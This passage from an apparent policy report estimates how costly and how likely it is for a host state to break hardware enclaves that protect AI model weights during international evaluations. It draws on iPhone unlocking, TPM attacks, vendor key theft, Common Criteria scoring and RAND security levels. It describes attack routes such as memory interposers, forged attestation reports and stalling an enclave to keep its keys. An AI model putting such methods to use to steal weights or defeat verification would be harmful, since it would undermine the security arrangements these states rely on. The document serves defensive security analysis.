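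The vendor exploited software flaws rather than attacking the chip. Schneier (2021), in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone*, quotes a Washington Post account that identifies the vendor as Azimuth Security, an Australian company. One of its researchers had found a flaw in open-source code that Apple used to connect accessories, and a colleague combined an exploit for it with others. A source had separately told Motherboard that Azimuth built the tool. The phone held only information about the shooter's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

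### The cheaper method

Several outside experts had suggested that the FBI instead copy the phone's storage chip, guess a few passcodes, write the copy back before the phone erased itself, and guess again. On 24 March 2016 Comey told reporters that this "doesn't work". That September, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge published a demonstration that it did, using second-hand phones from eBay and inexpensive parts from local electronics distributors.

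The phone accepted the old copy, including the old count of wrong guesses, because it did not check that the copy was current. DDRop exploits the same missing check in server memory. Skorobogatov did not have to extract the key from the phone's processor, because the processor tested each guess. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so at five guesses per copy he would need at most 2,000 rounds. Assuming 90 seconds per round, the search would take at most 50 hours.

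Skorobogatov's equipment cost far less than the $900,000 the FBI paid, but that comparison leaves out his labour. If he had worked full-time at $200,000 a year for the six months between Comey's statement and the publication of his paper, his labour would have cost $100,000, a ninth of what the FBI paid.

Part of the difference paid for a lower risk of destroying the evidence. Skorobogatov had to work out an undocumented protocol by monitoring the signals between the storage chip and the processor. His wiring distorted those signals, and twice the storage became so corrupted that the phone would not start. He got one phone working again by restoring its factory settings, which would have destroyed the evidence on the FBI's phone. The FBI could have practised on other phones first, but it had a court date, and nobody had yet shown that the method worked.

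The price a state pays to break a device depends on its deadline and the consequences of a failed attempt, as well as the device's strength. A host state with a year's notice and many identical servers could look for a cheap method, as Skorobogatov did. With five weeks' notice, it would have to buy whatever method a vendor had nearly finished, as the FBI did. If no vendor was close to finishing one, money alone might not produce a method in time.

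Comey's mistake also gives the relying state reason to put little weight on an official's assurance that nobody can attack a machine in a certain way, even if the official is sincere. Comey had good technical advice and a strong interest in opening the phone, yet he publicly dismissed a method that one academic then made work with cheap parts.

### US research on commercial security chips

The clearest evidence of a state's own laboratory work comes from documents Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA. *Apple's Special Sauce* (Baker, 2015) reproduces an article by The Intercept about them. Researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, presented attacks on Apple's products at a secret annual conference that the CIA had sponsored since 2006.

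The researchers' main target in 2011 was a key that Apple had built into every A4 processor, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. The key decrypts the phone's startup firmware, which the researchers wanted to search for flaws. One group tried to recover the key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and another planned to take the chip apart.

Neither group claimed success in the summary of its talk. The first said it would discuss its progress (ACLU, *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*). The second was still working out where on the chip Apple had stored the key, and was comparing the A4 with known products from Samsung, its suspected manufacturer (ACLU, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*). The first devices with an A4 had gone on sale nearly a year earlier. In 2012 the researchers gave a talk on Apple's next processor,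 but the programme included no summary and referred interested colleagues to a CIA official.

Tom's Guide's *Why It's So Hard for the CIA to Hack Your iPhone* explains that an attacker with the key would still need Apple's secret signing key to install altered firmware. The researchers still wanted the firmware because, they complained, US intelligence depended on a very small number of software flaws, which Apple kept fixing.

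A year earlier, researchers at the same conference reported a successful attack on trusted platform modules (TPMs), small chips that store a computer's keys. The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) reproduces the summary of their work. They used publicly known attacks on TPMs from five manufacturers and reported that they could obtain private keys by measuring power use. They also reported results from electromagnetic measurements with the chip still on its motherboard, and a new attack that needed only one measurement. Outsiders have not checked these claims, but experts told Motherboard that the result was not very surprising for an attack of this kind.

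A state laboratory could therefore extract keys from small security chips with mostly public methods, but the key in the A4, a new phone processor at the time, was harder to extract. The A4 is the closer comparison because an attestation key also sits in a large processor. But every A4 had the same key, so extracting it once would have helped against millions of devices. An attestation key belongs to one chip, so a state would have less reason to spend years on it unless the evaluation was very important.

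The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015), a leaked budget document, shows that a US project to defeat commercial security products requested $34.3 million for 2013 and aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 products. That averages about $690,000 per product. With just over 200 staff, the project could give each product about four person-years.

This average is close to what the FBI paid for one iPhone method, but it is a crude figure. It may be too high, because the project also had other tasks. But the 50 products were a goal, not a count of successes, and many were probably easier to break than a server processor. The budget is better evidence of how a state organises such work. It paid for a permanent staff to study products before anyone urgently needed to break them.

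### From months to hours

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who broke chips for a living, described his attack on an Infineon security chip. He opened the package, removed the top of the chip and tapped the internal wires that carried unencrypted data, using a focused ion beam to rearrange the circuit. He had to get past firmware traps meant to detect this kind of attack, according to Hackaday (2010).

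Tarnovsky took six months to break a TPM chip, and the same reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially, according to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, puts the time at about nine months. Tarnovsky said that once he had the technique, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours, so the first break took roughly 160 times as long as a repeat. At the hourly rate implied by the $200,000 figure, the labour for each further chip would cost about $1,250.

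The Xbox One, released in 2013, follows the same pattern. Its first-stage program went unbroken for about 12 years, but Gaasedelen can now expect to break another console in about eight hours, given his success rate of one in 10,000 attempts and assuming each attempt takes three seconds.

In both cases the attacker could repeat the attack quickly because the chip was the same. When Microchip revised the program in its key-storage chip, Hériveaux's team had to find new vulnerabilities. Skorobogatov would have had to change his equipment for some other iPhones of the same model, because their storage chips came from other manufacturers and used two sets of wires instead of one. A software method like Azimuth's may also stop working when the vendor updates the device. A host state that has already broken one processor model can therefore count on repeating the attack in hours only if the evaluation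 uses that model with firmware on which the attack still works.

Whether a first break is worth its cost also depends on how many products share the chip. Hackaday reports that Tarnovsky's attack extended to Infineon chips in Xbox 360 accessories, some phones and satellite television equipment. According to IEEE Spectrum, manufacturers sold about 100 million TPMs in computers in 2007. A criminal could recover the cost of six months' work from many devices. A host state that wants the secrets of one server has to justify the whole cost by those secrets, though it could also use the method for ordinary espionage against cloud computers.

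Pay-television cards are a longer-running example, because pirates wanted free channels and card makers kept changing the design. *Tamper Resistance*, a smartcard paper from the 1990s, describes one of these changes. Writing to a card's memory takes 12 volts, which newer pay-television cards produced themselves from the normal 5-volt supply. An attacker could therefore no longer stop the card from changing its memory just by interfering with an outside contact. But the paper points out that an attacker could find the card's large capacitors under a microscope and destroy them, so that the card could not erase its memory while the attacker examined it.

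A server chip that destroys its attestation key when it detects tampering needs power and a working circuit to erase the key. A host state that could disable this circuit first would regain unlimited attempts, but it would have to find the circuit and reach it without triggering the tamper detection.

### Getting the key from the vendor

A host state that can get the vendor's keys doesn't need to break the chip. A stolen certifying key, which signs the chips' own keys, would be more useful than a single attestation key. It would work for any number of chips, so the cost per machine would be close to zero.

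There is good evidence that states steal keys from manufacturers. The Intercept's article, as Baker reproduces it, describes how the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ broke into the networks of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. They spied on its employees online and took large numbers of the keys that protect mobile phone calls. The article gives no cost for the operation.

SIM keys are easier to steal than attestation keys should be. The phone network must know each SIM's key, so a copy always exists outside the card. A chip's attestation key needs no copy, because others only have to know the matching public key. Whether a copy exists anyway depends on how the manufacturer sets up its factory. Apple puts a second key in its processors that is unique to each device and that, according to The Intercept's article, Apple does not keep.

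The position at Intel and AMD is less clear. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that both companies almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they ship, because they need those secrets to issue certificates, but it describes this as speculative. Even a vendor that kept no chip secrets would need its certifying key whenever it made new chips or replaced attestation keys after a patch.

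Registering the chip helps only partly here. If the host state forged a certificate for a new key, the relying state could notice that the key differed from the one on record. But an ordinary firmware update also changes the attestation key, so the relying state would have to record the new key after each update, with inspectors present.

A government can also try to compel the vendor. In the San Bernardino case, a court ordered Apple to write software that would switch off some of the phone's protections. The phone would run that software only with Apple's signature, so Apple could have complied without giving the government any key. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request 41 days after the order, before the judge had ruled. The case does not settle whether a US court would force a vendor to sign software against its own customers, but it does show that a public legal fight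 can take longer than an attack a contractor has nearly finished.

Secret demands could be faster. US agencies can send a national security letter, which demands records and forbids the recipient to reveal the letter. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, according to *Physical integrity*, which suggests that such a letter could make a chipmaker disclose the keys of individual machines. This is also speculation, since a signing key is not an ordinary business record and it's unclear whether a letter could demand one. *Physical integrity* adds that a government would also need the cloud operator's help, but a host state is already the operator, so the keys would be enough.

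### Why the vendor's country matters

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. If the United States hosted the evaluation, the direct cost of a legal order might be a few months of lawyers' time, and a willing company might need no order. If China hosted it, China would have to break into the vendor's network, recruit an employee or attack the chip. The Gemalto theft makes a network break-in plausible, but a vendor could make its certifying key much harder to steal by keeping the key on machines with no network connection.

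A US host would still face a large indirect cost. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that if a multi-billion-dollar business stole from its customers on a government's orders, one whistleblower could destroy it. Foreign customers would also abandon a chipmaker caught forging attestations. A government might accept that damage to get a rival's best AI model, particularly if it expected the forgery to stay secret.

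The relying state could ask for hardware from vendors in different countries, but this would protect the evaluation score more than the secrecy of the model's weights. The two states could run the same evaluation on two machines from different vendors and compare the results, so a forger would have to corrupt both machines. But if each machine held the whole model, the host state could steal the weights by breaking either one. *Physical integrity* makes the same distinction for networks of enclaves, where additional operators make a false result easier to catch but a secret harder to keep.

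Gloria Z suggests using keys from several parties, so that no vendor could produce a valid report alone. Another option is to derive a chip's identity from tiny physical variations from manufacturing that nobody chose or recorded. The factory would then not need to inject a key, but the relying state would still have to know that the chip in the server was the one it had registered.

### What stays out of the record

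Most successful attacks by states probably remain secret. In the lawsuit over the iPhone fee, the Justice Department argued that "hostile entities" could use the information to develop countermeasures. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the head of the FBI's national security hacking unit understood that his classified techniques were off limits in criminal cases, a division he called a "line in the sand". Criminal investigations would therefore reveal little about the FBI's best tools. The NSA reportedly failed to open the San Bernardino phone, but it may have had a working method that it preferred not to expose in a criminal case, or it may have had none.

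The public record also omits failures, which biases it in the other direction. Suppose a laboratory spends six months on each of 20 chips and breaks five. If it presents only the successes, outsiders see five breaks that took six months each, but the laboratory spent 120 months in total, or 24 months per success. The Apple A4 research is unusual because a leak exposed the project before anyone knew whether it would work. The public knows of the FBI's early failure mainly because the FBI had to explain to a court why it needed Apple's help.

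Outsiders cannot calculate how far the two biases offset each other. Some states may already have cheaper methods than the public cases suggest, because successes can stay hidden. Failures can stay hidden too, so a state starting on a new chip cannot count on finishing in Tarnovsky's six months. The published prices, from about $200,000 to $1.3 million, come from attacks that worked, so they are better estimates for a state that already has a promising method than for one that still has to find one.

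Servers are also harder to attack than these older targets in some ways and easier in others. TPMs and television cards are smaller and far simpler than server processors, which makes their circuits easier to map and their signals easier to measure, and attackers can afford to ruin dozens of them. But their makers expected physical attacks and designed against them, while server processor vendors exclude most physical attacks from their threat models and leave the memory bus exposed.

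A host state attacking an enclave during an evaluation would have less time than the FBI had with the iPhone. The phone kept its data for as long as the FBI needed, including the ten weeks before the right unit began calling vendors. An enclave deletes the model at the end of the run, so a state that started ten weeks late might find nothing left to read.

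## Expert judgement and formal ratings of attack difficulty

An attacker can have a smart card in hand from the day a bank issues it, so the card industry has needed a way to measure how hard a chip is to break. It uses a points system under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying product security. Researchers in AI security have instead described attackers with different resources and asked experts what each could do. Both approaches can cover attacks that nobody has publicly demonstrated on a current server, but neither gives the price of an attack.

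### The points system for smart cards

In the EU's version of Common Criteria, a licensed laboratory attacks the chip and scores the easiest attack it finds. The score, called the attack potential, adds up points for the effort in two phases. Identification is devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another copy of the chip, and the laboratory assumes that a different attacker does this from written instructions. The phases correspond to development cost and per-machine cost, but the points don't measure money.

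Both phases get points for time, expertise, knowledge, copies of the chip and equipment. Knowledge points depend on how closely the manufacturer guards the design information the attacker needs. The number of copies matters because some attacks destroy chips or work only on a few of them. Equipment points depend mainly on the purchase price of each tool. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are standard, those up to €200,000 are specialized and anything above that is bespoke. Identification also gets points if the attacker needs special samples, such as chips with known keys or with some protections switched off.

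The table gives the points from version 2 of *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency. ENISA's web page for the guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2, dated December 2025, as the applicable version.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour: 0/0; under a day: 1/3; under a week: 2/4; under a month: 3/6; over a month: 5/8; over four months: 6/10 |
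| Expertise | layman: 0/0; proficient: 2/2; expert: 5/4; experts in several fields: 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0/0; restricted: 2/2; sensitive: 4/3; critical: 6/5; known to only a few individuals: 9/not practical |
| Copies needed | under 10: 0/0; under 30: 1/2; under 100: 2/4; over 100: 3/6 |
| Equipment | none: 0/0; standard: 1/2; specialized: 3/4; bespoke: 5/6; several kinds of bespoke: 7/8 |
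| Special samples | public or not needed: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 (identification only) |

If the easiest attack scores 15 points or fewer, the product gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate" and 31 or more "high". An attack rated "not practical" on any factor also counts as high. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, shows the same bands in its slides and notes that the general Common Criteria method does not separate the two phases.

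### Scoring an interposer and an invasive attack

The EU wrote this guide for smart cards and similar devices, not for servers. Another guide, SOG-IS's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), covers larger equipment such as smart meters and the modules that companies use to store keys. The scores below therefore only illustrate how the smart card table would rate two attacks on an enclave. In each cell, the first number is for identification and the second for exploitation.

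| Factor | New interposer | Published interposer | Invasive key extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 3 | 3 + 3 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 7 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Copies needed | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 7 + 6 |
| Special samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 34 |
| Rating of the product | basic | none | high |

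In the first column, nobody has published the method. Specialists in hardware and software need more than a month to develop it, after which a proficient technician can repeat it within a day. In the second column, the attacker starts from published designs and code, as the host state now can with DDRop, and gets them working within a month. In the last column, a laboratory images 10 to 29 practice chips and then uses a focused ion beam to reach the key on the target. The laboratory needs several kinds of tool that cost more than €200,000 each, and spends less than a week on the target.

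A smart card vulnerable to the published attack would get no rating, however well it resisted the ion beam, because the easiest attack determines the rating. Publication can lower an attack's score because, under the guide, the laboratory stops awarding points for the work of inventing an attack once the certification authorities regard it as established.

These totals depend on judgement. If reproducing the published interposer took an expert, its score would rise from 13 to 16, just enough for a basic rating. The guide also allows an evaluator to classify specially made equipment as bespoke. Applying that to the new interposer's circuit board would give the attack 11 points for equipment instead of 3, even though the board's parts cost very little. The total would rise from 20 to 28, and the rating from basic to moderate. The invasive attack's rating is less sensitive to judgement, since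 it would still be high with three fewer points.

### Where the points stop rising

The scale was not designed to rate attacks by intelligence agencies. Points for time stop rising after four months, and a laboratory may use that last step only if its measurements justify extrapolating that far. Points for expertise reach their maximum when an attack needs experts in two or more fields, and points for equipment reach theirs when separate steps need different kinds of bespoke tool.

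Suppose a company has three specialists attack a chip for five months with €1 million of equipment, and an agency has 300 specialists attack it for three years with €500 million of equipment. In the identification phase, each attack would score at most 6 points for time, 7 for expertise and 7 for equipment. A rating of "high" therefore does not indicate whether the chip would stop the agency or only the company.

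The certifying laboratory's effort is small as well. According to ENISA, testing a new chip from scratch at the most demanding level should take about three person-months, and an evaluator is unlikely to attack a product for longer than three months. At an assumed salary of $200,000 a year, three person-months cost $50,000. The evaluator can estimate how long a slower attack would take, but only if they have thought of that attack. A high rating is good evidence that a small, skilled team found no easy attack, but much weaker evidence about what a hundred times as many people would find.

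Some of the points also measure obstacles that a host state may already have overcome. An attack that requires the manufacturer's critical design documents gets 6 points for identification, but an agency might have stolen those documents years ago for another purpose.

A certificate would still be useful because the vendor would have to let a laboratory try physical attacks that Intel and AMD now exclude from their threat models. A chip vulnerable to a cheap attack like the published interposer would fail. A treaty could require a rating of "high" as a minimum without treating it as proof that the chip can resist an attack by a state.

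### RAND's five categories of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) classifies attackers by their resources instead of scoring attacks. It defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes the abilities of those below it. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed against the corresponding category. OC3 covers a mixed group that includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

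*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which builds on RAND's levels, describes an operation at the top level as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. At $200,000 a year each, their salaries alone would use up the $1 billion in five years.

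The infrastructure a state already has may matter more than its budget. RAND warns against judging a system by the full price of an attack, such as $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. A state develops such tools continually and reuses them many times, so one more operation costs it much less. If an agency already used an enclave attack to spy on cloud computers, it would only need to adapt that attack.

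To judge what each category could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and scored how feasible each was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion and not a mathematical average.

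The methods on the list closest to breaking an enclave are side-channel attacks and the penetration of physical hardware security. These are among the methods on which the experts disagreed most, while their views on ordinary hacking were fairly similar. They also agreed less about the strongest attackers (OC4 and OC5) than about weaker ones. An evaluation enclave in a rival's building involves all of these areas of disagreement, so RAND's interviews give no firm consensus on whether it would withstand attack.

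RAND's cautions suggest that the scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also assumed for most of its analysis that a foreign state would be trying to steal the weights secretly. It warned that companies would have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services were willing to use state power against them. A relying state that sends its model to the host's building is in much the same position as those companies.

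RAND still uses this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five categories to the theft of research ideas. The study's participants rated human intelligence, such as recruiting an insider, as highly feasible for every category of attacker. Ideas are easier for an insider to take than weights are, but a host state still has little reason to spend $20 million breaking a chip if it can get the same model for less through an employee of the company that built it.

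### What the SL5 standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of their standard in March 2026. They lead a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft focuses on requirements that take years to prepare for, including new hardware and new buildings.

The draft calls for AI chips that stay secure even if the machine around them is compromised. Each chip must be able to prove its identity and which firmware it is running, block the host computer from accessing the chip's memory, and run only authorised code. Chips must encrypt the data they send each other. The cores and memory, where the data has to be unencrypted, need protection against tampering.

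Current products fall short of this, because NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor's enclave and vendors exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a possible solution in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. If such a design worked, breaking the processor's enclave with an interposer would no longer give the host state access to the GPU. The state would have to attack the AI chip itself, which would probably cost much more. But Thiergart and colleagues note that such hardware features take years to develop, so a treaty that needs an evaluation soon could not rely on them.

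The site requirements draw on US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, shielded so that radio signals cannot escape. Wireless devices are forbidden. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must be sealed and shielded. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times. Alarms require a response within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the occupants store their material.

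These measures would make it very difficult for an outsider to attach an interposer. They would not hinder the host state, which would build the room, vet the staff and respond to the alarms. The shielding could even help the state by hiding its work from the other side.

Some of the rules would be useful if the two states shared control. The standard requires two people to authorise important operations on the weights, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key between them. If each state supplied one of those people, neither state could open the server alone. The relying state would depend on its own guards at least as much as on the chip, and the cost of an attack would include the cost of getting past those guards.

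The SL5 standard's agreement with RAND is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments would be. The standard takes its levels from RAND, and three security executives, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, contributed to both projects.

### How the verification papers describe attackers

Papers on verifying AI agreements assume attackers with similar resources. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly against a secret, non-state project with $1 billion and good hardware expertise. He treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a more ambitious threat. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chip, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in its cryptography.

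Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in firmware and licensing checks. Well-resourced non-state groups can also glitch a chip or measure its power consumption. States can open chips, probe them, edit their circuits and reverse engineer whole designs. He argues that a defense against the first two tiers only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. For states, he sets a more modest standard, that tampering should leave traces.

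The tiers are useful for showing which attacks only a state can carry out, but they could mislead a reader into thinking a state would start with those attacks. The host state would presumably try an interposer, which a group in the second tier could also build, before opening a chip.

Petrie and colleagues have also proposed FlexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure checks what an AI chip is doing and erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. As Ansari quotes them, they are confident that some version is feasible but say that "early versions may need to compromise on security". They expect that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews, are similarly cautious about on-chip security.

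An early version that compromises on security might be good enough to catch a company that exceeds a computing limit. It is harder to accept for evaluating a secret model, because the relying state cannot take the weights back if the enclosure fails. The security needed therefore depends on what the host state would gain from a single successful attack.

### A budget is not a price

Petrie and the SL5 task force chose the $1 billion figure to describe the attacker they want to withstand. It is not an estimate of what it costs to break an enclave. An enclave facing that attacker might fail against a device that costs a few hundred dollars, or it might hold.

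Petrie uses the $1 billion figure for a non-state project, while Thiergart and colleagues use it for a leading state. The figure looks more like a round number for "very large" than a finding about either kind of attacker.

Ansari's tiers do not include budgets, and RAND's scores measure how likely an attack is to succeed, taking into account whether the attacker would be willing to pay for it. A score of 4 could describe a cheap attack that often fails or an expensive one that a state would fund. The smart card points are closer to a cost estimate because they rate particular attacks, but there is no fixed rate for converting them to money.

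Of the evidence considered so far, the equipment cost of the interposer experiments is still the closest to a price for breaking a current enclave.

### Whether invasive attacks scale

Ansari argues that invasive attacks by states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. This argument is reasonable for a treaty that limits how a country uses thousands of AI chips, but it is much less reassuring for a single evaluation.

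Suppose that an invasive attack costs $20 million to develop and $100,000 for each machine. Both numbers are illustrative, not measured. The total costs would be:

10,000 machines: $20 million + 10,000 × $100,000 = $1.02 billion

one machine: $20 million + $100,000 = $20.1 million

A defense that makes the attack more expensive to repeat would hardly affect a host state with only one server to attack. Developing the attack accounts for more than 99% of the total cost for one machine, whereas repeating it accounts for 98% of the total for 10,000. If engineers made each repetition ten times as expensive, the total for 10,000 machines would rise to about $10 billion, but the total for one would rise only to $21 million.

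A laboratory that could process one chip a week would need about 192 years for 10,000 chips. A hundred such laboratories would still need almost two years, and the number of specialists who can operate the tools may be a tighter limit than money.

Petrie's design is meant to protect at least 10,000 chips, so it can benefit from this difference. His billion-dollar attacker has an average of $100,000 to spend on each of 10,000 chips, but could spend the whole $1 billion on a single evaluation server.

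Even for large numbers of machines, the scaling argument fails if the attacker can reuse what it steals. It can reuse an attestation key, for example, when the relying state accepts reports from any genuine chip. ENISA similarly gives no exploitation points to a smart-card attack that reveals a master key shared by every card. Registering each chip forces the host state to repeat the attack to extract a separate key for each machine.

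Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor in the design or the factory would affect a whole production run. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If every chip contains the backdoor, carefully examining one could reveal it. But inspectors who destroy 100 chips at random have only a 1% chance of finding the altered one if the host state has altered just one in 10,000. Sampling protects a large population of chips well, but for a single evaluation the inspectors would have to examine, without destroying it, the chip that the two states intend to use.

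## How long one evaluation must stay secure, and a worked estimate

An enclave has to resist the host state only until its secrets have lost their value or the state has nothing left to attack. For a single evaluation, that could take a few weeks or several years, and the chance of a break differs greatly between the two.

### Four periods

If we assume the relying state names the processor 23 days before the evaluation and the run takes a week, the lead time is 30 days. The UK pilot's tiny test took minutes, but testing a frontier model on long tasks could occupy a server for days.

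After the run, governments need time to decide how to respond to the score, and the weights and questions may have to stay secret even longer. Each period gives the host state time for a different attack.

| Period | Assumed length | Attack that must succeed within it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the run | 23 days | forging an attestation report to obtain the weights |
| The run | 7 days | reading the model from the live enclave |
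| Until governments act on the score | 3 months | passing off a second, false report as the original |
| Until the weights lose their value | 4 months or more | recovering secrets from what the host state has kept |

A delay before the decision can help the relying state. If researchers publish a flaw in the server's firmware during those three months, or inspectors find an altered memory module, the relying state can throw out the score and demand a new test, although it has no such remedy for stolen weights.

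### What the host state can keep

Most of the enclave's secrets exist only during the run, but a later attack can still succeed if the host state has kept a recording, kept the chip, or kept the machine running.

The relying state sends the weights over a network, where the host state can record every encrypted message. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) explains how the protocol determines what a later theft of keys would reveal. In some older protocols, one long-term key protects every session, so a thief who gets it can decrypt all the recordings. Newer protocols such as TLS 1.3, which secures web traffic, create a fresh key for each connection and then discard it, so a stolen long-term key cannot decrypt old recordings. This property is called forward secrecy.

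A large quantum computer could still calculate the discarded keys from the recorded messages. The researchers simulated this by modifying the software to save each short-lived key, then using those keys to decrypt the traffic. With forward secrecy, a quantum attacker would have to repeat the calculation for every session. That would seriously hinder an agency that has recorded millions of connections, but the host state wants to decrypt only one. If the weights must stay secret for many years, the two states should use a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers.

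Recordings from the memory bus lose their value sooner, once the processor destroys the memory key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes AMD's memory key as ephemeral, so extracting the chip's permanent secret a year later should not recover it. Replaying recorded ciphertext into a new enclave, as in Battering RAM, works only while both enclaves use the same key.

But the host state can postpone the key's destruction. It controls when the server's programs run, so it could pause the enclave just before the enclave deletes the model's weights and leave the machine switched on for months while engineers try to break into it. The evaluation software can make this conspicuous by erasing the weights before it sends the score, because a host that paused the enclave before the erasure would have no score to deliver.

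A chip that the host state keeps still contains the permanent secret that underlies its attestation key. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* points out that AMD's design has no mechanism to limit the lifetime of attestation keys. If the state extracted the secret after the run, it could decrypt any file that the enclave had saved under a key derived from that secret, so the evaluation software should save nothing under such a key.

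The secret would also let the host state sign false reports about the past. Because newer AMD firmware can compute the keys of older versions, a host state that broke next year's firmware on the same chip could sign a report that appears to come from this year's firmware. It could copy the relying state's random number from the original report. A third country that saw both reports could not tell from the signatures which was genuine.

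The two states can prevent this by giving a neutral party a copy of the result on the day of the run. They could also inspect the processor and then destroy it together, which would cost very little compared with the value of the model.

*Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) proposes a stronger design, in which an isolated circuit generates a separate signing key for each report. The circuit sends data out but accepts none from users. An attacker who reads one signing key from memory cannot use it to forge earlier or later reports. But the design depends on keeping the key generator private, and a host state with a laboratory would attack that circuit.

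### How long the secrets keep their value

Weights lose much of their competitive value once the host state can get an equally capable model some other way. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of when that happens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single capability index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

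Four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Epoch AI also counts the lag from a model's release, but a government would probably want the evaluation done before then. If the evaluation took place three months before release, a four-month lag would mean seven months of secrecy.

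The average may also be wrong for a particular model. A developer might keep its most capable system to itself, and open models could take much longer to match it. A rival could also learn design choices from the weights and copy them in its next model.

Concerns about misuse last longer, because a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. Whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. For these reasons, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the misuse risk from openly released dangerous models persistent and irreversible. The same would be true of stolen weights that the host state passed on or failed to protect.

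The danger from a stolen copy shrinks once criminals can download an equally capable model. In AISI's hacking tests, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. But AISI warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the larger jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. If governments stopped developers from releasing such models openly, a stolen copy might for years be the only one available without safeguards.

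The relying state can partly choose how long its test questions must stay secret. If it uses them once and retires them, they must stay secret only until the model has answered. If it wants to reuse them, they must stay secret for longer, because a leak would let developers train their models for the test. Some questions about weapons contain dangerous knowledge, so a leak could do harm even after they are retired.

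### A simple model of the chance of a break

A short formula shows how the available time affects the risk:

probability of a break = 1 − (1 − s) × exp(−L/τ)

Here s is the chance that the host state already has a working method when the lead time begins. L is the time available, and τ is the average time the state would need to develop a method if it had none. The enclave stays secure only if the state starts without a method and fails to find one in time. The formula multiplies those two chances and subtracts the result from 1 to give the chance that the state breaks the enclave.

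Take a hypothetical hardened enclave with s = 0.3 and τ = 2 years. Over 30 days, L/τ is 30/730, or about 0.041, so the enclave survives with probability 0.7 × exp(−0.041) = 0.67, and the chance of a break is about 33%. If the secrets must stay safe for another four months after those 30 days, the chance rises to 43%, and for another eight months, to 52%. If the host state has a full year in total, it is 57.5%.

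The 43% applies only if the host state has kept something it can still attack after the run. If the enclave's keys are short-lived and no copy survives, L ends with the run and the chance stays at 33%, which is ten percentage points lower under these assumptions.

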